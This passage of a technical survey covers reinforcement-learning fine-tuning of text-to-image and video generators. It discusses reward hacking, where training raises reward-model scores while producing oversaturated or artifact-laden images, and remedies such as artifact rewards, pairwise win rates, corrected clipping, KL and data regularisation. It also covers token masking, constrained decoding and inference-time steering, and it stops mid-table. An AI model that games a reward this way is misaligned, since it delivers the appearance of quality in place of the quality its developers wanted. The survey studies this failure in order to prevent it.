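These studies of Flow-GRPO use the same model and the same trained weights, so they are not independent tests of reward training in general. Bhatnagar also tested FLUX.1-dev with a similar reward and found a comparable overall gap between one image from the trained model and the best of 16 from the original model, but only automatic judges scored those images.

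### A reversal on harder prompts

In *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, Wang and Ying (2026) found that training can also reduce what a model achieves over many tries. They used GenEval 2, whose 800 prompts each combine 3 to 10 elements, such as "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows". The table shows the average score of the best image, as chosen by the scoring model itself.

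| Images per prompt | Original model | Flow-GRPO | QUPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.235 | 0.229 |
| 8 | 0.419 | 0.441 | 0.462 |
| 32 | 0.568 | 0.566 | 0.596 |
| 128 | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.700 |

The model trained with Flow-GRPO led with one image, but the original model caught up at 32 images and was ahead at 128. The same reversal occurred with three other training methods and with BAGEL, a generator with a different design. In text rendering, however, the trained models' lead shrank but did not disappear, and on a human-preference score it stayed about the same.

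Wang and Ying explain the reversal by looking at the whole range of rewards for each prompt. If ΔQ(u) is the change that training makes to the reward at quantile u (where u = 0.5 is the median image), the trained model's lead with N images is

∫ ΔQ(u) N u^(N−1) du, for u from 0 to 1

The average score of a single image weights every quantile equally, whereas for the best of 128 images, half of the weight falls on the top 0.5%. Training had improved typical images but made the rarest and best ones worse. In a related result, Zhang and Liu found that a model's images for the same prompt were about a third less varied after training.

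Wang and Ying propose QUPO, which changes the training objective to a weighted sum of the expected best rewards from groups of different sizes. An image then gets credit for how much it improves the best result in a group. With this objective, the trained model outperformed the original at every number of images tested.

The reversal does not necessarily contradict the finding on position. Wang and Ying report averages over prompts that mix several skills, which can hide a large gain in one skill. GenEval 2 also includes larger counts and actions, such as one animal chasing another, that Flow-GRPO's training prompts did not cover. In Zhang and Liu's training run, new abilities were slow to extend beyond familiar objects. If the same is true of Flow-GRPO, its new abilities may not extend to these prompts.

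Scoring errors could also contribute to the reversal. Wang and Ying scored images with Qwen3-VL-8B, a multimodal model that Bhatnagar also used as a judge. In Bhatnagar's tests, it wrongly accepted 35% of the incorrect images selected from the original model's output, but only 19% of the trained model's incorrect images. Choosing the highest-scoring of 128 images makes such mistakes more likely to affect the result, so people would need to check the selected images to establish how much of the reversal is real.

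## Reward hacking: higher scores, worse pictures

A judge's mistakes matter more when training searches for high-scoring images, since some images score well only because of those mistakes. Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving the quality developers wanted it to measure, or while making that quality worse. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses a strict definition, under which a reward is hackable if some model that maximizes it does worse on the true objective than the reference model. The true objective for images has no formula, so researchers look for hacking with human judges or with scores not used in training.

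*Reward Sharpness Aware Fine Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) compares reward hacking to adversarial attacks, in which tiny changes to a picture greatly raise a classifier's confidence in a label. Reward models have a similar weakness because they are accurate only for images like those they were trained on, and reward training can lead the generator to produce images unlike these.

### One generator, four rewards

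In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the token-based generator Janus-Pro-1B for about 3,000 steps with each of four rewards: the preference score HPSv2, the object detector Grounding DINO, a multimodal judge fine-tuned to check images against their prompts, and a mixture of HPSv2 and the detector. They tracked each run with eight different scores.

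Training mostly raised the scores that resembled the reward being used. When HPSv2 was the reward, preference and aesthetic scores rose, but object detection and agreement with the prompt got worse. When the detector or the judge provided the reward, the reverse happened. Three broader scores, including PickScore, did not rise steadily in any run. The HPSv2 run collapsed soon after step 1,200.

Training on HPSv2 produced oversaturated images with unrealistic colors, and adding the detector did not fix this. The detector and the judge led to plain scenes centered on the requested objects, with less variety. All four runs also produced structural artifacts, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

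To see why training had not removed these artifacts, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs, each with one clean and one flawed image for the same prompt. They counted how often each reward model gave the clean image the higher score. The accuracy figures in the table count a tie as half a correct answer.

| Reward model | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
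| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| Fine-tuned judge | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

HPSv2 scored the clean image higher only slightly more often than chance. The detector and the fine-tuned judge usually gave both images the same score, presumably because a warped racket is still recognizable as a racket. When their scores differed, the clean image scored higher about three-quarters of the time, so these two rewards mostly fail to detect artifacts. Aesthetic Score did worse, favoring the flawed image in 58% of pairs.

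### Adding a reward for what the others miss

ArtifactReward, in the last row, is the researchers' own remedy. They ask the multimodal model Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, and use the probability of "no" as the reward. They improved the wording of the question instead of retraining the model. In an automatic procedure, a language model examined misclassified images, explained what was wrong with the current wording and suggested new versions, and the versions that worked best were kept. This took only about 200 labelled examples. The 0.80 may be inflated if those examples closely resemble the test pairs.

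The next table shows the effect of adding ArtifactReward to HPSv2 training for Janus-Pro-1B and Janus-Pro-7B. GPT-4o scored the images on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require world knowledge.

| Model and training | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, original | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| 1B, HPSv2 | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| 1B, HPSv2 and ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 |
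| 7B, original | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| 7B, HPSv2 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| 7B, HPSv2 and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |

On the smaller model, realism rose from 0.45 to 0.58 and the aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55. Hong and colleagues expected this trade-off because part of the earlier aesthetic gain came from exaggerated color.

The table also complicates their account, because HPSv2 training alone improved the 1B model on all three measures. GPT-4o therefore rated the trained model above the original despite its artifacts. The 7B model is a clearer case of hacking, since its aesthetic score rose while realism and consistency fell. ArtifactReward raised its realism above the original level but left consistency slightly below it.

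Combining rewards can only correct faults that at least one of them penalizes. On the 1B model, HPSv2 and the detector together gave better realism (0.48) than either alone, but the artifacts remained because neither reward penalizes them reliably. Adding ArtifactReward to the mix raised realism to 0.58.

### When tiny score differences drive training

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, saw a more abrupt failure when they trained FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO and HPSv2. The score kept rising, but around step 160 the images became severely oversaturated. With UnifiedReward as the reward, the images gradually turned unnaturally dark. The researchers blame the way GRPO scales scores within each group of images for the same prompt, which magnifies trivial differences when the scores are nearly equal.

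Their method, Pref-GRPO, replaces scores with comparisons. A judge model compares every pair of images in a group of eight, and each image's reward is its win rate, the share of comparisons it wins. In one test in the table, the researchers kept UnifiedReward's scores but converted them into win rates. Their benchmark, UniGenBench, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro for detailed checks on 600 prompts. In a sample of these checks, Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators 83% of the time.

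| Reward for FLUX.1-dev | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 62.9 | 22.42 |
| HPSv2 | 58.8 | 59.3 | 22.62 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP | 61.8 | 64.9 | 22.61 |
| UnifiedReward, scores | 63.6 | 67.3 | 22.88 |
| UnifiedReward, win rates | 64.3 | 68.1 | 22.91 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.5 | 70.5 | 23.02 |

Training on HPSv2 made the model worse at following prompts, even though its PickScore, another preference score, went up. A second reward model of the same kind can therefore fail to detect the damage. Adding CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, reversed the decline in prompt following on both benchmarks but only partly reduced the oversaturation.

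Wang and colleagues conclude that relative comparison is what mainly stabilizes training, because converting UnifiedReward's scores into win rates made the darkening much milder. But on UniGenBench, the conversion accounts for only 0.7 of the 5.8 points that separate Pref-GRPO from ordinary UnifiedReward training. The rest came with the switch to a judge that is given both images at once.

Win rates also do not remove the amplification that the researchers describe. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, give an example with two groups of CLIP scores:

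- 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390
- 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369

Both groups yield advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, although the score differences in the second group are a tenth the size and may be noise. Converting the scores in either group to win rates gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which yield the same advantages. However, win rates prevent one unusually high score from producing an extra-large advantage, which may explain the milder darkening.

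Sun and colleagues take the opposite approach and give larger reward differences more weight. They subtract the group's average from each reward, raise the size of the result to a power above 1, keep its sign, and normalize over the whole batch. With a power of 2, a difference ten times as large gets a hundred times the weight. On FLUX.1-dev, their method reached 0.67 on GenEval, while DanceGRPO with the same rewards fell to 0.54. This should work when large differences are real and small ones are noise, but it would also amplify any large error the reward model makes.

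Pref-GRPO takes longer to run because the number of pairs it compares grows with the square of the group size. Computing the rewards took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3 for groups of eight, and 22 instead of 5 for groups of sixteen. The method tolerates some judging errors. When the researchers reversed 10% of the comparisons at random, the UniGenBench score fell only from 69.5 to 67.9.

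### A limit on updates that rarely applied

GRPO also has a built-in safeguard, clipping, which should stop training from pushing a successful step too far in one update. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, found that it almost never worked for successful images in Flow-GRPO. Clipping acts on ρ, the ratio of a denoising step's new probability to its old one. If δ is the change in the step's mean and z is the random noise drawn at that step, then

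log ρ = −‖δ‖² / (2σ²Δ) + δ·z / (σ√Δ)

The second term averages zero, but the first is always negative, so log ρ is below zero on average. For images with a positive advantage, clipping applies only when ρ rises above its upper limit, which never happened in the researchers' measurements. The spread of log ρ also varies with the noise level, so nearly all the clipping at the lower limit happened in the last denoising step.

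GRPO-Guard adds the first term back and multiplies the result by σ√Δ, which leaves δ·z. The ratios then center on 1, and the same clipping range works for every step. A further correction reduces the difference in update size between steps from about twentyfold to about 2.5-fold.

The researchers compared models at similar levels of the training reward. The table shows the average of three other quality scores, with the untrained model set to 1.

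| Model and training reward | Without GRPO-Guard | With GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GenEval | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, text accuracy | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev, text accuracy | 0.96 | 1.02 |

GRPO-Guard helped in every case, but GenEval training still left Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium 11% below its original quality. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that better clipping cannot correct errors in the reward. They also ran all these tests without a KL penalty, which preserved most image quality during GenEval training in Flow-GRPO's original experiments. The table therefore does not show that GRPO-Guard protects quality better than the penalty.

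### Staying where the reward is reliable

The KL penalty keeps the generator close to the reference model, whose outputs the reward model is more likely to judge correctly. It limits the effect of a wrong score but doesn't correct it. In one of Hong and colleagues' pairs, HPSv2 gave the clean image 0.3293 and the flawed one 0.3362. If the reference model is equally likely to produce either, the flawed image is exp(0.0069/β) times as likely as the clean one in the tilted distribution. That is about twice as likely at β = 0.01 and nearly a thousand times as likely at β = 0.001.

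A larger β also holds back real improvements. Fan, Wei and colleagues, in *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models*, call this a dilemma of any fixed penalty and adjust the penalty's strength automatically during training. But weakening the penalty everywhere can worsen results on some prompts. Zhang and Liu examined Flow-GRPO's GenEval models and found that the success rate had dropped by more than 10 percentage points on ten of the 553 prompts when the model was trained without the penalty, and on one when it was trained with it.

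GARDO applies the penalty only to images whose reward looks suspicious. It measures an image's uncertainty as the share of the batch that the image beats on the training reward, minus the average share it beats on two other scores, Aesthetic Score and ImageReward. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the training reward but only 30% and 40% on the others has an uncertainty of 0.60. The GARDO paper reports that penalizing the most uncertain images, about 10% of them, is enough to prevent reward hacking. GARDO also periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the model being trained, so that the penalty does not pull the model back toward its old abilities.

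Both choices carry risks. In Hong and colleagues' test, Aesthetic Score tended to rate the flawed image higher, and ImageReward rated the clean one higher in only 66% of pairs, so these two scores may miss structural artifacts. If they miss a fault before an update, the new reference model will contain it.

Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, argue that the penalty itself can fail. They trained NVIDIA's video model Cosmos2.5 with a strong penalty, β = 0.1. The measured divergence stayed stable, but noise textures still appeared in the videos. They explain that the penalty compares the trained model with the reference model only on noisy states that the trained model produces. As training moves those states away from the data the reference model learned from, the reference model's predictions become unreliable, and matching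 them no longer indicates a realistic video. Small differences at each denoising step can also add up to a large shift.

Their method, DDRL, drops this penalty and anchors the model to data. Each update combines the usual reinforcement learning on generated clips with ordinary denoising training on clips from a dataset. If the original training data are unavailable, the reference model can generate the dataset in advance. Ye and colleagues prove that the full objective leads to the data distribution tilted by exp(r/β). Their experiments omit a reward transformation that the proof requires, so the guarantee does not strictly cover them.

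Human voters preferred DDRL's videos to those of the untrained model, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO in all eight settings tested, by 3 to 23 percentage points. The settings covered two model sizes, two rewards, and generation from text or from an image. In text-to-video training of the 2-billion-parameter model on VideoReward's scores, DanceGRPO reached a higher reward than DDRL (0.715 against 0.604), but voters preferred DDRL's videos by 10.5 percentage points.

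The same votes suggest that reward training without DDRL is not always harmful. In seven of the eight settings, DanceGRPO lost to DDRL by a smaller margin than the untrained model did. But in a separate test after 256 training iterations, voters preferred the untrained model's videos to those of both DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO. The harm probably depends on the settings and on when training stops, and it cannot be detected from the reward alone.

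*Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that the direction in which reward training changes a model matters as well as the size of the change. Before any reward training, classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the prompt's effect, raises the image model Z-Image's GenEval score from 0.258 to 0.667 and improves its picture quality. The paper therefore uses the original model's guidance to regularize the direction of each update, alongside a reward-training method like DiffusionNFT.

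### Many seeds, one picture

A model can also lose variety while each picture remains good. The average reward of a group does not show this, because 24 copies of an image that scores 0.9 have a higher average than 24 different images that score 0.8. In the GRPO-Guard comparison, PickScore training without the correction raised the average quality score to 1.16, but the model drew distorted body proportions and nearly identical faces from different random seeds.

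Zhang and Liu explain how this can happen even though the sampler's noise stays the same. The network learns the path from noise to picture. When training makes a successful path more likely, it also bends paths that start from similar noise toward the same result. In the extreme case, every seed leads to one of the group's best images.

Flow-GRPO's GenEval training reduced the variety among images generated for the same prompt. For each of 200 prompts, the model generated images from the same eight seeds before and after training. DINOv2, a network that represents an image's content as a list of numbers, was used to measure the distance between each pair of images for a prompt. The average distance fell from 0.36 to 0.24. The drop was largest for prompts about position, from 0.39 to 0.22. On these prompts, the trained model had gained the most accuracy but tended to use one standard layout.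 Without the KL penalty, different seeds produced nearly identical compositions.

To counter the loss of diversity, GARDO increases the advantage of high-scoring images that differ from the others in their group. The increase never turns a negative advantage into a positive one, so the method does not encourage a bad image just because it is unusual. He et al. tested the method on a small artificial problem with several clusters of high-reward points. DDPO with a strong KL penalty hardly raised the reward, and with a weak one it collapsed onto too few clusters. The diversity term alone recovered all the clusters, including one that the original model rarely produced, and the complete method also reached the maximum reward. They also report more varied output from real image models.

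It is less clear how much variety a method should restore. Wrong images differ in many ways, so part of the drop in variety that Zhang and Liu measured comes from making fewer mistakes. Comparing only the correct images from each model would separate that effect from a real loss of variety.

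## Token masking, from language models to visual generators

Constrained decoding, the other tool from language models, needs no reward and prevents bad outputs rather than making them less likely. The method is mature for text, and *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports speeds close to those of unconstrained generation. Few published uses involve images, and most of those control something other than what the picture shows.

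### How masking works on text

Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, describe the general algorithm. Each new token takes four steps:

1. The language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary.
2. A checker reads the text so far and tests each token as a possible continuation.
3. The software sets the probability of every token that fails to zero and rescales the others to total 1.
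4. The sampler draws the next token from those that remain.

*Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) explains that a token fails the test if no valid output could follow it. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a small grammar whose only valid outputs are 00000 and the 16 five-digit binary strings that start with 1. Both digits pass the first check. The checker then forbids 1 at every later step if the sampler drew 0, and forbids nothing more if it drew 1, so the output is valid either way.

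The guarantee depends on judging every prefix (unfinished beginning) correctly. If the checker accepts a prefix that cannot be completed, generation later reaches a point where no token is allowed. A parser can judge prefixes for formats such as JSON, although one model token may cover several grammar symbols or only part of one. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) points out that the simple automata behind many masks cannot handle rules that depend on context, such as a ban on using a variable before the program defines it.

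Maninger and colleagues tested masking on code that calls web services, using masks built from each service's published specification. Masking eliminated illegal addresses, methods and arguments. When models wrote the whole call, the share of correct calls roughly tripled on average, but it did not reach 100% because a legal call can still be wrong for the task.

### Valid outputs in the wrong proportions

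Suppose the model in the binary example gives each digit a probability of 1/2 at every step. All 32 strings are then equally likely, and the restricted distribution gives each of the 17 valid ones a probability of 1/17. Masking also produces only valid strings, but it produces 00000 half the time instead of 1/17 of the time, because the first digit is 0 with probability 1/2 and 00000 is the only valid string that starts with 0.

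The exact correction multiplies each permitted token's probability by the chance that the unconstrained model would then finish a valid output. That chance is 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1, so the corrected probability that the first digit is 0 is 1/17. A diffusion sampler needs to know the chance that a partly denoised image will end up valid, and this chance is hard to compute for both kinds of model. *GrammarRL* (2026) calls exact conditioning generally impractical and instead keeps the mask on during reinforcement learning, so that the model learns from its masked outputs.

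Özgü and colleagues use 1,000 sample outputs per grammar to train a small model that estimates the correction from the parser's internal state. Compared with plain masking, their method cut the KL divergence from the restricted distribution by a factor of four to five and took at most 25% longer.

### Why most pictures have no usable mask

Image tokens are easy to mask. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, which covers widely used open-source AI software, shows how to do this for Emu3, a model that generates images token by token. The code builds the list of permitted tokens from the requested height and width, the set of visual tokens, and special markers such as the end of a row. The mask ensures that the tokens form a complete grid of the right size but doesn't affect what the picture shows.

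A mask that enforces "exactly three cats" would require a list of the tokens that make a cat. No such list exists, because the decoder turns each token into pixels in combination with its neighbors. In *reAR*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's wrong tokens with other wrong tokens whose codebook entries were closer to the correct ones. The share of correct tokens stayed the same, but the decoded images came closer to the originals.

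Different tokens can also represent nearly the same picture. In *Autoregressive Images Watermarking through Lexical Biasing*, Hui, Song and colleagues (2025) reconstructed photographs using only 10% of the 4,096 tokens in the image generator VAR's vocabulary, with little loss of quality. Forbidding 90% of a vocabulary may therefore exclude very little content.

Hui and colleagues also used a hard mask during generation to create a watermark. The generator may use only tokens from a secret list, and a detector later checks for an unusual number of them. When the list contained 10% of the vocabulary, another generator, VQ-GAN, sometimes failed to draw the requested kind of object. Evidently, a set of tokens large enough to copy a picture can be too small to generate one step by step. Hui and colleagues preferred a version that only makes the listed tokens more likely.

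Even a perfectly enforced rule about tokens may not be detectable in the finished image, because encoding the image again often produces different tokens. *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation* (Jovanović, Labiad et al., 2025) reports that when generated images were decoded and re-encoded, only 66% of the tokens matched the originals on average, compared with 99.5% for text. *BitMark for Infinity* (Kerner, Meintz et al., 2025) reports that for the image generator Infinity, about 2.4% of tokens and 77% of the bits that make them up matched. Watermark detectors therefore rely on statistical tests.

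The order of generation is a further obstacle. Suppose Janus-Pro has finished 16 of its 24 rows of tokens and the picture shows two cats. A third could still appear below, so the checker forbids nothing. The same holds for each following row until there is no room left for another cat. At some row the condition became impossible to meet, but no grammar identifies that row, and by then the top of the picture is fixed. If the mask did force a third cat into the last few rows, the result would resemble 00000 in the binary example, valid but generated far more often than it should be.

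Some generators do not use this order. *Prompt-Guided Image Editing with Masked Logit Nudging in Visual Autoregressive Models* (2026) describes how VAR models predict a series of grids, each covering the whole image, from coarse to fine. But the decoder combines all the grids, so a single token has even less meaning by itself.

### Layouts, drawings and bricks

Masking works better when the model writes a description of the picture that a program can read. *LayoutFormer++* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) generates page layouts, using five tokens to give each element's type, left position, top position, width and height. If the user asks for one image and two buttons, the mask forbids a text box. If a button must be no wider than an image that is already 40 units wide, the mask forbids widths above 40. The software also removes very unlikely values. If no values remain, it returns to an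 earlier step and tries again, up to a set number of times.

The table shows the share of conditions that the layouts violated.

| Condition | No mask | Mask | Mask and backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Element types, app screens | 5.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Relations between elements, app screens | 33.0% | 12.8% | 11.8% |
| Relations between elements, document pages | 16.1% | 5.7% | 3.9% |

The checker can verify an element's type as soon as the model chooses it. A relation involves two elements, so it can't be checked until the model places the second, which may then have no acceptable value left. Because the number of retries is limited, some violations remain. Masking also made the layouts less realistic. For relations on app screens, masking alone raised the FID score, which measures the distance from real layouts, from 5.1 to 8.6. Adding backtracking brought it down to 6.0.

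Token masking also suits vector graphics, because an SVG file is code that lists shapes and their coordinates. *Evaluating Constrained Iterative Refinement for Scalable Vector Graphics Generation with Off-the-Shelf VLMs* (Perlman, Beetham and colleagues, 2026) tests two Qwen3.5 models on redrawing pictures as SVG files, with and without a grammar for a subset of the format. The table gives the share of files that compiled and, for those files, a measure of similarity to the original picture.

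| Method | Compiled, no grammar | Compiled, grammar | Similarity, no grammar | Similarity, grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 63% | 83% | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Redraw everything at each round | 11% | 65% | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Edit by writing code snippets | 50% | 38% | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Edit by setting parameters | 65% | 70% | 0.63 | 0.60 |

When the models made a drawing from a written prompt in one attempt, the grammar barely changed the compile rate (84% without it, 83% with it).

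Perlman and colleagues describe the constrained output as valid by construction, so the compile rates should be close to 100%, but they do not explain why the rates were lower. Files cut off at a length limit would fail, because a grammar guarantees validity only for finished output. Files with values that the grammar allows but the renderer rejects would also fail. The researchers suspect that the limited grammar pushes the models toward unlikely shapes, which would explain the lower similarity. The constrained drawings were also much shorter, at about 400 tokens instead of 1,700 for a single attempt.

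Some conditions, such as the stability of a toy-brick structure, depend on the whole design. *Generating Physically Stable and Buildable Brick Structures from Text* (2025) presents BrickGPT, which writes a structure as a list of bricks. The software checks each brick as it is generated and redraws it until it is valid, which has the same effect as masking all the invalid bricks. A structure of individually valid bricks can still collapse, so after the design is complete, the software calculates its stability, removes everything from the first unstable brick onward, and continues from there. *BrickAnything* (2026) also combines checks on single bricks with a rollback at the end.

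In *Rollback-Free Stable Brick Structures Generation* (2026), Xu, Bai and colleagues drop these checks and instead train the model with rewards for stability and avoiding collisions. This makes generation orders of magnitude faster, but stability becomes a soft constraint.

### Keeping part of an image fixed

Some generators start with a grid of blank positions and fill them in over several rounds. In each round, the network predicts several unknown tokens from those already known (*Semantic One-Dimensional Tokenizer for Image Reconstruction and Generation*, 2026). To preserve part of a photograph, a developer can encode the photograph, fix the tokens for that part and let the model fill in the rest. This technique, called inpainting, needs no checker because the fixed tokens never change.

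The guarantee covers only the tokens. The pixels can still change, because encoding loses detail and newly generated neighboring tokens can affect how the decoder renders the fixed region. Preserving the exact pixels requires copying the original region back into the finished picture, which may leave a visible seam. The method also requires tokens that correspond to places in the image. *Semantic One-Dimensional Tokenizer* instead produces a short sequence that describes the image as a whole, so there may be no separate tokens to hold fixed for one corner.

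### Adjusting probabilities in discrete diffusion

Filling in blanks in any order is a form of discrete diffusion, which some language models also use. A checker for these models must decide whether a text with gaps can still be completed into a valid one. *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (2025) presents an algorithm that makes this check and guarantees valid output unless the search runs out of time.

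Grammars are a poor fit for totals, such as "at least ten words about the ocean". Tomasi, Moor and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Guided Decoding for Constrained Discrete Diffusion*, handle these by adjusting token probabilities instead of forbidding tokens. Each token j gets a score b_j, and the scores over all L positions should add up to at least R. At each step, the sampler draws from probabilities proportional to

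p_j exp(λ b_j), with λ = λ_start exp(−η g)

Here p_j is the model's own probability, and η controls how strongly the multiplier λ reacts to g, which measures how far the output is ahead of an even pace. Whenever the sampler reveals a token j, g changes by b_j − R/L. If the output falls behind, g becomes negative, λ grows and helpful tokens become more likely. Once the output is ahead, λ shrinks and the probabilities return to p_j.

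For example, a story of 256 tokens should include ten ocean words, each with a score of 1. At an even pace, it would have 2.5 ocean words after 64 tokens. If it has one, g is −1.5. With η = 2 and λ_start = 0.1, λ rises to 2.0, and the probability of an ocean word that was at 1% rises to about 7%. If the story has four ocean words instead, λ falls to 0.005 and the probability stays at about 1%.

Tomasi and colleagues tested the method on children's stories, molecules and music playlists. The table's first two result columns show the share of outputs that met the condition, and the third shows the share of tracks in the requested subgenre.

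| Method | Ten ocean words | Molecular weight of at least 350 | Tracks in subgenre | Sampling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.5% | 29.4% | 1.1% | 1× |
| Fixed increase for helpful tokens | 81.9% | 41.4% | 1.7% | 1.03× |
| Guidance by a trained classifier | 0% | 42.8% | 1.9% | 1.09× |
| Optimization at every step | 38.0% | 42.2% | 9.2% | 7.28× |
| Primal-dual guidance | 92.1% | 48.5% | 9.3% | 1.03× |

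Primal-dual guidance did best on all three tasks and added almost no sampling time. On playlists, optimization at every step did nearly as well, but its KL divergence from the original model was more than twice as large.

Unlike masking, the method does not guarantee compliance. As with the tilted distribution, no probability falls to zero, and the condition applies to the expected total rather than to each output. The theory also limits only the expected violation. Revealed tokens never change, so a shortfall near the end may be impossible to make up. Tomasi and colleagues suggest rejection sampling or a final check for uses that require strict compliance.

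None of the tests involved images. The method needs scores for individual tokens that add up to the condition, and visual tokens have no such scores for a condition such as "cat". Particle methods, which run several samples in parallel and copy the promising ones, can use a judgment of the whole image instead. Multipliers are also used in continuous diffusion.

### Planning in words before drawing

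An image model that can also write text can plan a picture before drawing it. In *From "What" to "How"* (2026), Yan, Liu and colleagues train Janus-Pro-7B to do this and call the result CoR-Painter. The model first writes what they call constraints, for example that a bottle should stand on top of a backpack. It then writes a detailed description and generates the image tokens.

Despite its name, the software does no masking at any stage. GRPO training rewards the model for including both written parts, keeping the prompt's content in the text, and producing a matching image. The plan influences the image tokens only as a longer prompt would.

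On T2I-CompBench, the score for spatial relations rose from 36.0 for the original Janus-Pro-7B to 63.8. It was 60.9 without the written constraints and 54.7 without the description, so the description contributed more. As with Flow-GRPO on GenEval, the detector used for the test score, Grounding DINO in this case, also supplied part of the reward, which may inflate the gain. On GenEval, accuracy rose from 0.79 to 0.90 for position but only from 0.59 to 0.63 for counting.

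Because the plan is text, a developer could use token masking to guarantee that it lists exactly three cats in three separate places, but the picture could still show two or four cats.

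## Steering a trained model while it samples

Token masking needs discrete tokens and a checker that can evaluate unfinished output, and most image generators have neither. Steering methods work with ordinary diffusion models. They use a reward to change how the model samples and leave the trained weights alone, so a developer can switch rewards without retraining. They usually aim to sample from the tilted distribution, where λ = 1/β is the strength of the reward. They need extra computation for every image.

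### Best-of-N

The simplest method generates N pictures from different starting noise, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest reward. If each picture succeeds with probability p and the judge recognizes a success, the chance of getting at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each picture independently has probability p of meeting the constraint, the chance that at least one of four meets it is 76% when p = 0.3 and less than 4% when p = 0.01. Reaching a 90% chance takes 7 pictures when p = 0.3, 230 when p = 0.01, and about 2,300 when p = 0.001.

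Best-of-N is hard to beat when successes are common. In *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) used ImageReward to choose the best of four pictures from Stable Diffusion XL. This raised the GenEval score from 0.557 to 0.635, while a version of the model fine-tuned with DPO scored 0.581 with one picture. But best-of-N uses as much computation on failed pictures as on good ones. If the layout is wrong after 20 of 100 denoising steps, the sampler still completes the other 80.

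### Gradient guidance

Gradient guidance uses the reward during sampling. Each denoising step has four parts:

1. The network computes the velocity v, which gives the denoised estimate x_t − t v.
2. The reward model scores this estimate, after the decoder has turned it into pixels if the generator works in latent space.
3. Backpropagation through the reward model, the decoder and the generator shows how a small change to each number in x_t would alter the score.
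4. The sampler takes its ordinary step and adds a nudge in the direction that raises the score.

With c as the strength of the nudge, the new step is

x_{t−Δ} = x_t − Δv + Δc ∇r(x_t − t v)

The nudge makes a high score more likely but, unlike projection, does not aim to land exactly in a feasible set.

Early estimates can steer the sampler wrongly. In the dataset of black and white pixels, where the score is the square of the pixel's value, all finished outputs score the same, so the correct nudge is zero. But at t = 0.5 with x_t = 0.3, the score of the grey estimate has a gradient of about 1.5, so the method pushes the pixel toward white without improving the final score. In a real picture, such pushes can produce noisy images unlike any the network learned to denoise.

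Like training with reward gradients, the method works only with a differentiable reward. It is also slow because it requires backpropagation. When Singhal and colleagues guided Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ImageReward's gradient, generating an image took 20 seconds instead of 2.4. The ImageReward score rose from 0.187 to 0.668, but the GenEval score rose only from 0.44 to 0.45 and the HPS preference score did not change. Most of the gain was therefore specific to ImageReward.

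### Feynman-Kac steering

Feynman-Kac steering, Singhal and colleagues' method, needs no gradient. It belongs to sequential Monte Carlo, a family of algorithms that run many random simulations in parallel and repeatedly shift computation to the promising ones. Each simulation, here a partly generated picture, is called a particle. The reward can be any function of a picture, including a detector's count or a learned world model's rating of physical plausibility.

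1. Start k particles from different noise.
2. Denoise them all for a number of steps with a random sampler.
3. Score each particle's denoised estimate and convert the score into a weight.
4. Draw k particles from the current ones, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to the weights. This copies promising particles and drops others.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the pictures are finished, then return the one with the highest reward.

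The table works through the first draw for four particles, with λ = 2.

| Particle | Reward of estimate | Weight, exp(2r) | Chance per draw | Expected copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 6.05 | 0.51 | 2.04 |
| B | 0.6 | 3.32 | 0.28 | 1.12 |
| C | 0.3 | 1.82 | 0.15 | 0.61 |
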